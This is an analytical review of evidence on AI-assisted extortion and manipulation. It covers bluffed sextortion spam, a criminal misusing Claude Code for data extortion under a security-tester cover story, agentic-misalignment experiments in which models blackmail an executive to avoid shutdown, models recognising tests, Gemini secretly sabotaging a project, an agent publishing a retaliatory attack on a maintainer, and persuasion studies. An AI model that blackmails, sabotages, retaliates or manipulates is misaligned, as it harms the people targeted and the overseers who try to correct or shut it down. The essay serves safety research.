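Bluffs depend more on the writing, and the best data on bluffed sextortion predate modern language models. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) analysed 4,340,736 emails, most of them sent in late 2018 and early 2019. The senders typically claimed, falsely, to have hacked the recipient's device and filmed them watching pornography, and demanded payment in Bitcoin.

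As proof of the hack, many of the emails quoted a password that the recipient had supposedly used. The researchers looked up a sample of these passwords in 21 public collections of stolen data and found about half of them there. The spammers were passing off information that anyone could download as data from the recipient's computer.

Bitcoin payments are public, so the researchers could trace the money. The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, of which 245 had received funds. The researchers added other addresses that the same owners appeared to control, then filtered out transfers that did not look like payments from victims. They estimated that the scheme had earned at least $1.3 million in 11 months. One person or group probably controlled most of it.

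At $500 each, a typical demand, that is about 2,600 payments. This count can't be converted into a success rate because no one knows how many emails the spammers sent. A spam filter had stopped every email in the dataset, so the money came from people who received other copies.

Spammers could profit even if very few recipients paid. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that spammers could rent a network of infected computers for $10,000 a month and use it to send 100 million emails. Twenty payments of $500, or one for every five million emails, would cover the rent.

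Extortionists earned more than a million dollars by sending a form letter with at most one personal detail, and they never had to answer a reply. Model-written bluffs would have to beat that baseline. If extortionists start collecting more money, they may be writing better bluffs, but they may also be sending more of them or getting more past the filters. Spammers in 2018 tried to evade filters by swapping synonyms and adding deliberate mistakes, and a model could vary the wording without making the message look careless.

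The study cannot show whether quoting a password made people more likely to pay. Emails that quoted a password or phone number did not demand more money, but the amount demanded doesn't show how victims responded. The spammers varied their prices by language, asking for more in English than in almost any other. They don't seem to have checked which messages worked, since they reused the same Bitcoin addresses across different campaigns.

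This tracing method could provide the missing measurement. If extortionists gave each version of a letter its own payment address, anyone could compare how much model-written letters and form letters brought in. Researchers would also have to estimate how many people received each version and check that the model-written ones didn't go to richer or more frightened recipients. But they would observe real decisions to pay without threatening anyone.

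### Faked images

Image generators may change sextortion more than language models do, because they let an offender extort a victim without first gaining her trust and persuading her to send pictures. In June 2023, the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photos from social media into sexual images and using them for extortion. The victim knows the picture is fake, but her classmates or employer may not, which gives the offender leverage.

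This complicates the use of sextortion as an early warning. Cases could rise sharply while offenders did less manipulation, since they would no longer have to win anyone's trust. A rise caused by chatbots that are good at gaining trust would have quite different implications for catastrophic manipulation, but an analyst could not tell the two apart from a single total such as NCMEC's. The analyst would also need to know how the offender got the image and how long he and the victim had talked first.

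Faked images may also make pure bluffs rarer. The spammers of 2018 only claimed to have recordings because they had no easy way to produce any. Someone sending the same email today could use a public photo of the recipient to fabricate a picture and attach it. Researchers would then have fewer of the threats that best reveal a model's skill at deception.

### Data extortion

Companies and public bodies face a similar crime, in which thieves copy their files and threaten to publish them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He told Claude he was an authorised security tester.

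Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and chose which data to steal. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and some were higher. Claude also planned other ways to make money if an organisation refused to pay, including selling the data and blackmailing people whose details were in it.

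Anthropic describes the notes as "psychologically targeted", but the personalisation it reports is mostly factual, such as the victim's exact finances, the number of employees and the regulations a leak would breach. These facts help executives understand how much publication would harm them, so they are a means of coercion rather than manipulation. The deadlines of 48 to 72 hours come closer to manipulation because they leave victims less time to think, but extortionists set short deadlines long before they had AI models.

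Anthropic does not report that any of the organisations paid. Even if several did, it was probably more because of the stolen files than the wording of the demands.

The case is much better evidence of skill at finding leverage. Claude could go through many files, pick out what would hurt their owner most and decide how much to demand. A misaligned model seeking leverage over an employee would need the same skill. But a person had set the goal and written the standing instructions, so the case is evidence of what the model can do under direction and how readily it complied when given a cover story.

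Data extortion has since become faster. In 2026, Anthropic disrupted several operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. In one case, the attackers breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another, they stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay.

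Here, the models mainly helped attackers to more quickly break in and sort through what they found. An extortionist with a terabyte of genuine records hardly needs persuasive prose. If such attacks keep increasing, they will be a warning about hacking far more than about manipulation.

### Testing models on sextortion

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sextortion directly. It has 500 prompts about risks to children, in 12 categories. Some are written as if by a child confiding in a chatbot, and others as if by someone who wants help to harm a child. One category in the second group covers sextortion and other image-based sexual abuse, including requests about threats, tools that make fake nude pictures and silencing witnesses. The prompts contain no explicit material.

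Three language models grade each reply on whether it makes the harm easier to carry out, and the benchmark reports how often a model fails. Across all categories, Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3 percent of prompts, GPT-5.5 on 21.7 percent and GPT-5.4 on 58.0 percent. Fable 5 failed on 10 percent of sextortion prompts, although graders gave none of its failures a severe score. A typical category has about 40 prompts, so 10 percent is only around four replies.

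Claude Opus 4.6's grades make up 70 percent of the combined score, which might favour other Claude models. The combined grades agreed only moderately with parents' judgements, about as well as two parents agreed with each other. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 2 and 58 percent is too wide to dismiss.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues designed CAREBench to measure propensity, or how often models fail, rather than how harmful each failure is. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how convincing a model's threats would be. Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark doesn't test how a model would respond to a victim who hesitates or asks for proof.

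None of these studies or cases shows whether a threat written by a model makes more people pay than one copied from a script. The romance-baiting experiment comes closest to measuring an effect on real people, but it tested a friendly request from a trusted partner.

Decoys could fill part of the gap. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model pose as a customer and contact 53 people on Telegram who appeared to be selling sexual video chats. Some criminals use such chats to record and blackmail their customers. Thirty of the 53 disclosed a way to pay, eight broke off the conversation and the rest never answered. For safety, the researchers read every message before sending it. This is an easy test of deception because sellers want customers to know how to pay.

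A decoy that posed as an adult victim of sextortion would face a less cooperative partner. It could resist as real victims do, and researchers could record how the extortionist responded. If extortionists who used models adapted better than those who worked from scripts, that would be evidence that models improve one of the abilities that catastrophic manipulation requires. Even this experiment would not measure the effect on a real victim, because the decoy would never be afraid or pay.

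## Threats that models make on their own account

In the extortion cases described so far, a person picked the victim and wanted the money, and a model helped. A model might also threaten someone to get something nobody asked it to get, such as its own continued operation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of failure harmful compliance and the second agentic misalignment. In one of the paper's simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed harmful compliance when it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. If the model had chosen the target and the purpose itself, an identical threat would have been agentic misalignment.

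Developers can respond to harmful compliance by training models to refuse and by closing the accounts of people who misuse them. Neither measure helps with agentic misalignment, in which a model acts harmfully although no user has asked for anything harmful. Agentic misalignment also matches the threat model in which an AI system manipulates its overseers more closely than harmful compliance does.

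### The blackmail scenario

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. A model manages email at a fictional company, and its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Nobody suggests using the affair. The model can accept the shutdown, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown.

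Many models made the threat, often acknowledging in their written reasoning that it was wrong. In one example from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), the model described using the affair as an "ethical gray area" that could be considered blackmail. It went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that the experiments covered 16 leading models, with blackmail rates of 79 to 96 percent. That range probably describes only the models most prone to blackmail, because a later study by Gomez that adapted the same scenario found a rate of 38.7 percent across ten models. According to Hryszko, models in the original experiments also blackmailed the executive when their replacement would have had the same goals. Instructions not to endanger people reduced the behaviour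 but did not end it.

Hryszko then ran a simpler version of the scenario on four models, in which each model read the emails and replied once instead of acting over several steps. He added one of three paragraphs to the instructions. A neutral one gave facts about the company, a trusting one told the model that its colleagues had valued its judgement for 18 months, and a distrustful one mentioned doubts about AI and an upcoming performance review. The table shows how often each model resorted to blackmail or other coercive acts, such as leaking information, in 200 runs per condition:

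| Model | Neutral | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trusting paragraph more than halved Gemini's rate. The other models coerced people too rarely for the experiment to detect an effect.

Hryszko proposes that training rewards models both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, so a model that detects a threat switches from pleasing to coercing. The results support this only weakly. The explanation predicts that distrust would make Gemini more coercive, but Gemini's rate of coercion was slightly lower with the distrusting paragraph than with the neutral one. The trusting paragraph also said that the model was not being tested, so trust may not have caused the fall in coercion with that paragraph. In a second experiment, the trusting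 paragraph lowered Gemini's rate by 22 points when the model had a private space for reasoning and by 7 points when it did not. Hryszko concludes that the model needs room to reason before trust can affect it, but with 100 runs per condition, the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

Hryszko suggests that the other models' rates may be low because developers have trained the behaviour away since 2025. But developers seldom retrain a model after replacing it, so the simpler test is a likelier explanation for Claude Opus 4's low rate.

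Other replications also vary widely. *TrustMI* (2026) tested six open models on this family of scenarios, with an explicit goal and a threat of replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76 percent of 25 runs, while the other five never did. When the researchers adjusted the internal activity they associate with trust in the user, Qwen's rate ranged from 8 to 92 percent. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a much smaller replication, in which no model clearly carried out blackmail or corporate espionage.

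Blackmail rates depend on the model, its instructions and how many steps it can take, so a developer cannot look up and track a single rate for any model.

### Training that reduces blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the problem to a gap in Claude's safety training. Most of the examples of good behaviour that Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were conversations with a user, and they did not show a model acting by itself with tools such as email. They argue that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when its instructions gave it a name other than Claude.

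The researchers compared several ways to close the gap. They measured average misbehaviour across three scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

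A different set of examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers first had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

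In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Training on near copies of a blackmail test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly in this way. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A blackmail score is therefore useful as a warning only if developers have not trained the model to pass that particular test.

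Training can also introduce bad behaviour by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 generated sets of training examples that looked ordinary but produced one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the data predicted the effect in 63 percent of trials, against 50 percent for guessing. A model's low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence that its successor, trained on different data, will rarely blackmail.

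### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Anthropic itself calls the blackmail scenario "rather contrived and artificial" in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The assistant learns from the same inbox that an executive is having an affair and that it will soon be shut down, a combination that is unlikely in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something vivid. That motive is a reason to expect a scenario that is more dramatic than realistic, though it does not make the results false.

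An artificial test can still expose a real weakness. Kutasov and colleagues used the blackmail result to find a gap in Claude's training, and some of their fixes also improved the model's behaviour in tests unrelated to blackmail. That would be surprising if the blackmail result were only a quirk of one strange scenario.

The reply does not make the percentages reliable as forecasts, however. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their newer scenarios to the models they were testing, so the rates cannot be used to rank models or predict how often real assistants will misbehave. Real workplaces might also give models better ways to object. In Gomez's study, giving the models an independent channel for raising concerns cut blackmail from 38.7 to 1.2 percent. Much of the blackmail may therefore have happened because the models had no other promising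 way to object in the scenario, and a company could provide one cheaply.

Some critics argue that the models were only playing the part of an evil AI. The Next Web (2026) answers that the harm is the same either way. That is true for a victim, but the distinction matters for predicting when models will make threats, because a model that follows the conventions of fiction should be dangerous mainly in situations that resemble fiction. Kutasov and colleagues' own explanation gives the role-playing view some support. But Hryszko notes that in the original experiments Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real, the opposite of what conscious play-acting would produce.

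### Whether models recognise the test

Blackmail rates may be too high because the scenarios are contrived, or too low if models recognise that they are being tested. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. But Anthropic left Haiku 4.5's full results out of the report it published with the model. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often wrote that it was in a test, so the results might not show how it would behave in a real emergency.

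Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice across about 52,000 prompts, but it considered that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. Anthropic later examined the model's internal activity with a technique that matches patterns to words, and found that the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model threatened blackmail in about 7 percent of runs, according to Lynch and colleagues.

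Recognising the test therefore accounts for some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not all of it. IT Brief Australia reports that an earlier, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. If the two tests were comparable, suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested brought back only about a third of that rate. In similar experiments for the system card, the model misbehaved about 11 percent of the time on one set of scenarios, no more than Claude Sonnet 4, and never in a scenario about financial crime.

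These experiments are hard to interpret. Suppression may leave some recognition of the test in place, which would make the true rate of misbehaviour higher, or it may cause misbehaviour by damaging the model's reasoning. Anthropic also points out that the effect could occur without strategic deception, since recognising a test might make the model's ethical principles more salient.

Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues ran one of their newer scenarios 20 times on each of 12 models. In it, an assistant has orders to carry out an AI research project that it objects to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the project in 11 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight. Only one other model acted secretly, and only once, although most models sometimes intervened openly without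 permission.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

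In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the case, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. Shambaugh did not give in, and the project never adopted the code.

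The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the post drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but left it running for six days.

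The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file contained an instruction not to back down when right and a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an AI. He cites as evidence of autonomy the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity, the speed with which it researched and wrote long posts, and the contrast between its style and the operator's. But the operator had reason to play down any involvement, and could have sent the agent instructions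 at any time during those hours.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace in either case. That is true for victims, but the case's value as evidence about agentic misalignment depends almost entirely on how autonomously the agent acted. If the operator ordered the attack, it belongs with the harassment that people carry out using models. Even if the agent acted alone, a person had given it a combative character and told it not to ask for guidance.

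The agent published its attack first and put pressure on Shambaugh afterwards. It did not offer to stay silent in return for having its code accepted, so the attack was also not blackmail. The case is better evidence that an agent may retaliate in public than that it will blackmail someone.

### Willing to threaten or good at it

The blackmail experiments measure how willing models are to threaten people, not how well they can make anyone comply. In both Hryszko's experiment and Padhi and colleagues' harassment benchmark, another model judged the text and no real person received it. The blackmail scenario also gave the model its leverage.

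A high blackmail rate might be a sign of limited skill at manipulation. If the model threatens the executive openly, he learns that it is dangerous and has evidence to show others. A better manipulator might get him to postpone the shutdown by raising a plausible technical concern, and a test that counts threats would record this as good behaviour.

One of Lynch and colleagues' simulations comes closer to this kind of manipulation. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and it tried and failed to email outside auditors. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who feared losing her career if she spoke out. The model gave her evidence, told her that time was short and promised her every document if she acted, while repeatedly saying that the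 choice was hers. It helped her write a message that looked like a routine technical question, which she posted for researchers at other companies.

The model never threatened Jenny. Over many messages, it adapted to her reluctance and got her to do one specific thing that could have had serious consequences for her. A model would need to do both to manipulate its overseers. The researchers thought its reasoning showed real moral conflict rather than calculated manipulation, and its concern about the safety result was legitimate.

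But Jenny was another language model, playing a character who was already partly willing to act, so her agreement is weak evidence of how a real employee would respond. Lynch and colleagues also had no reliable automated way to count this kind of coaching, because many of the messages looked reasonable when read alone.

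## Whether manipulative tactics predict changed minds

Software can count crude tactics such as guilt trips much more easily than it can recognise the patient coaching that Claude gave Jenny. The count would still be a useful proxy if models that used these tactics more often also changed more minds. To test this, Akbulut and colleagues measured the tactics in a model's replies and the replies' effect on readers.

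### The Google DeepMind experiments

The researchers recruited 10,101 people online for nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. Each experiment covered one topic (public policy, personal finance or health) in one country (the United Kingdom, the United States or India).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked quickly but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

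About a third of the participants then read cards that argued mostly for one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to steer them towards one answer. In half of these conversations, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave only the goal and prohibited deceiving participants or inventing misinformation.

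Participants then gave their view again. For those who had started neutral or already leaning the way Gemini or the cards were arguing, the researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Someone who started at 60, for example, had to reach 80. For those who had started on the opposite side, the researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint.

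The researchers also gave participants a chance to act on their views. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and invest an extra $1 in the strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to see an adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

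To count manipulative tactics, the researchers chose eight from El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- maligning a group of people
- making someone doubt the people and institutions around them
- making someone doubt their own perception
- making false promises
- pressing someone to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

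A second language model checked every reply from the policy experiments for these tactics. It was 94.8 percent accurate on clear, expert-labelled examples, but on a harder set it matched human raters only 57.3 percent of the time. People also disagreed with each other about the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, experts' agreement with the model was 0.15, and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below zero.

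### More tactics, similar results

Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only a goal. The table compares this with the results of the same policy experiments, using shares calculated from the participant counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues published:

| Policy experiments | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only a goal | Cards |
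|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but this made no statistically significant difference to any of the four outcomes. With either set of instructions, it did better than the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference could be due to chance.

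Most of Gemini's influence in this study probably came from ordinary one-sided argument. When it was given only a goal, more than 90 percent of its replies contained none of the eight tactics, yet participants who talked to it still changed their minds more often than those who read cards. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence.

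However, the results suggest that telling Gemini to manipulate helped a little. The researchers compared its two sets of instructions on 12 outcomes across all three subjects. Three of the differences were significant, and all three favoured the instruction to manipulate. The largest was in health, where Gemini flipped 55 percent of opposing participants when told to manipulate and 41 percent when given only a goal. None of the other nine outcomes favoured the goal-only instructions. The 12 results are not independent, because each participant contributed to several of them.

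The tactics may not be why the instruction to manipulate helped. Only the version of Gemini without that instruction was told not to deceive anyone, so the two versions differed in more than one way. Participants in the health experiments also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable and more helpful, so they may simply have enjoyed talking to it more. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiments, so nobody knows how many Gemini used when it discussed supplements.

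The policy experiments could also have missed a real effect. If Gemini spread its tactics randomly over five replies, about 84 percent of participants would encounter at least one when it was told to manipulate, and about 37 percent when it was not. If encountering a tactic made people ten percentage points more likely to change sides, the share who did so would differ by about five points between the two groups. The observed difference was about three points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −3 to 9, so the tactics could have had an effect this large.

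### Fear, guilt and resistance

Akbulut and colleagues also found that maligning a group and casting doubt on people or institutions were more common in conversations that changed participants' beliefs, while appeals to fear and guilt were more common in those that did not. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants signed or paid for.

These correlations do not establish that fear and guilt backfire. Gemini could see each participant's replies, so it had more reason to try stronger tactics on those who kept disagreeing. Appeals to fear would then be more common in failed conversations even if they had persuaded some participants. The positive correlations are just as ambiguous. A participant who already distrusts the press may prompt Gemini to criticise it, and may also be easier to persuade on that issue.

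Researchers could settle the question by telling Gemini to use only one tactic, chosen at random, in each conversation. Any difference in results would be due to the instruction. They would also need a more accurate way to detect tactics, since random labelling errors make correlations look weaker than they are.

### Differences between subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. Among participants in the finance experiments who talked to Gemini when it was instructed to manipulate, 316 strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.963. Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 99/489, or 0.202. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, with a confidence interval from 3.65 to 6.21.

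Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 49.1 percent of people, compared with 16.8 percent for the cards, a share 2.9 times as large. The odds ratio is nearly five because odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common.

The same comparison gave much smaller odds ratios in the other two subjects:

| Subject | Strengthened belief after Gemini, told to manipulate | Strengthened belief after cards | Odds ratio |
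|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.1% | 16.8% | 4.76 |
| Public policy | 56.2% | 46.8% | 1.46 |
| Health | 58.7% | 57.7% | 1.04 |

The share of people who strengthened their belief after talking to Gemini was lowest in finance. Gemini looks most effective there by odds ratio, which is high mainly because the finance cards had so little effect. The health cards were written as reviews from other users, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Gemini's safety training may also have made it follow its instructions more closely when discussing health. Participants found it more repetitive and less engaging on that subject.

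King (2026), summarising the study for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, concludes that success in one subject does not predict success in another. The experiments show that a single figure cannot describe how manipulative Gemini is. But the experiments covered only one model, so they cannot show whether a model better than Gemini at manipulating investors would also be better at manipulating patients. A developer would need to know this to decide whether testing one subject gives warning about the others.

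Outcomes also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign up for something or give up money. But these comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had only read cards. The results therefore do not show that Gemini had more influence over Indian participants, who may have been more willing to sign petitions whoever asked.

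### What the experiments leave out

The study kept the stakes low for ethical reasons. Participants could give up at most a few dollars, and none took a real supplement. Each participant also had only one conversation. The study therefore provides little evidence about the major sacrifices and long-built trust that catastrophic manipulation would require.

The researchers tested Gemini's attempts to change the minds of people it was talking to, but not how well it writes manipulative material for somebody else to send. The results therefore apply more directly to a chatbot that misleads its own users than to an extortionist who asks one to write a letter. They also cover only text. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that remain untested. A patient manipulator would have the most opportunity in those settings. King says that Google DeepMind is looking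 for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs, and plans to study audio, video, images and models that act as agents.

The list of eight tactics also leaves out warmth, flattery and patience, so a count would probably miss most of what made participants trust Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting agent. The list omits threats as well. Gemini could warn participants about dangers, but it had no way to harm them if they refused.

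### Fear appeals and threats

An appeal to fear is the closest of the eight tactics to a threat. Psychologists have long studied such appeals, mostly in health campaigns that warn people about the dangers of smoking or of skipping cancer screening. Unlike Akbulut and colleagues, psychologists in this field use the term for accurate warnings as well as exaggerated ones. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. With an effect of this size, the average person who received the message would score higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

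This could be true even though Gemini's appeals to fear went with less belief change. The experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed compared frightening messages with others that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the audience's resistance could not have prompted the use of fear. They are therefore better evidence than the Gemini finding about whether fear works. But they do not show that it works better than the facts Gemini could have offered in the same reply, so fear might persuade people and still do so less than those facts would have.

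There is less evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccination. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which critics say that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases.

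A fear appeal also differs from a threat because a health campaign advises people on how to protect themselves from a danger it did not create, while a blackmailer creates the danger and demands something for his own benefit. His victim has good reason to resent him and to look for a way to stop him, so the average effect of health warnings cannot predict how often blackmail will succeed.

Some of the patterns may still carry over to extortion. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was within their power or would keep them safe. A victim of extortion likewise has little reason to pay if she can't afford to, or if she thinks the blackmailer will publish anyway. This would make the promise to delete an image an important part of the threat, and a skilled liar can make that promise more convincing. Fear appeals also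 worked better when they asked for a single action than for a repeated one. By the same logic, victims should be more willing to make one payment than to pay every month. These are only hypotheses, since the studies tested advice and not demands.

Only 71 of the 248 samples included a direct measure of how afraid people felt. Even in a well-established field, researchers have mostly inferred fear from the content of the message, and an automated count of threats relies on the same inference.

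### Benchmarks of willingness

Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade someone. According to Akbulut and colleagues, one such benchmark, PersuSafety, tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects that decision.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures how often a model tries to persuade someone of a given claim, whether or not it succeeds. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS.

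In August 2025, the four leading models in FAR.AI's comparison tried to persuade nearly every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. On clearly harmful subjects, even the most cautious model tried about a quarter of the time. In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reported that the rate on clearly harmful subjects had fallen to nearly zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. But Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

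These large differences show that a company can train a model to refuse most open requests of this kind. But they measure how readily the models comply, not how persuasive the models are. As with harassment, people can also make their requests look harmless.

Attackers can also switch to a model that refuses less often. Begmuratov (2026), in *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, gave 100 conspiracy claims to four downloadable models, which tried to persuade in 85 to 100 percent of cases. The small models' safety training also worked less well in Uzbek, which suggests that speakers of less common languages get less protection.

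### Simulated targets

Researchers can avoid the ethical problems of human trials, such as sending people cruel messages, by having one language model try to influence another. Such tests are also quick to repeat. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests persuasion this way, and Padhi and colleagues' harassment benchmark used a simulated victim.

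Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations as well as real ones, which makes it possible to compare them. The simulated participants discussed the same kinds of policy, with instructions about how much they knew and how strongly they should resist. The table shows how often Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic:

| Instructions to Gemini | Real participants | Simulated participants |
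|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Only a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

Gemini used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real people. The researchers think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation. They add that some of the gap may come from the instructions, since simulations let them give Gemini more aggressive ones than would be acceptable with real people.

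With both real and simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics roughly three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate. Simulations may therefore be good enough for checking whether a new version of a model manipulates more than the last one, but they cannot show how often it will do so with real users. When Gemini was told only to help a simulated participant reach a decision, 1.9 percent of its replies contained a tactic, though some of these may be false alarms because the judge makes mistakes.

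Simulated people are much less useful for measuring whether manipulation succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues instructed some of them to accept the model's advice and others to challenge it, so how often they gave in would depend heavily on the wording of those instructions. The researchers sensibly used the simulations only to count tactics.

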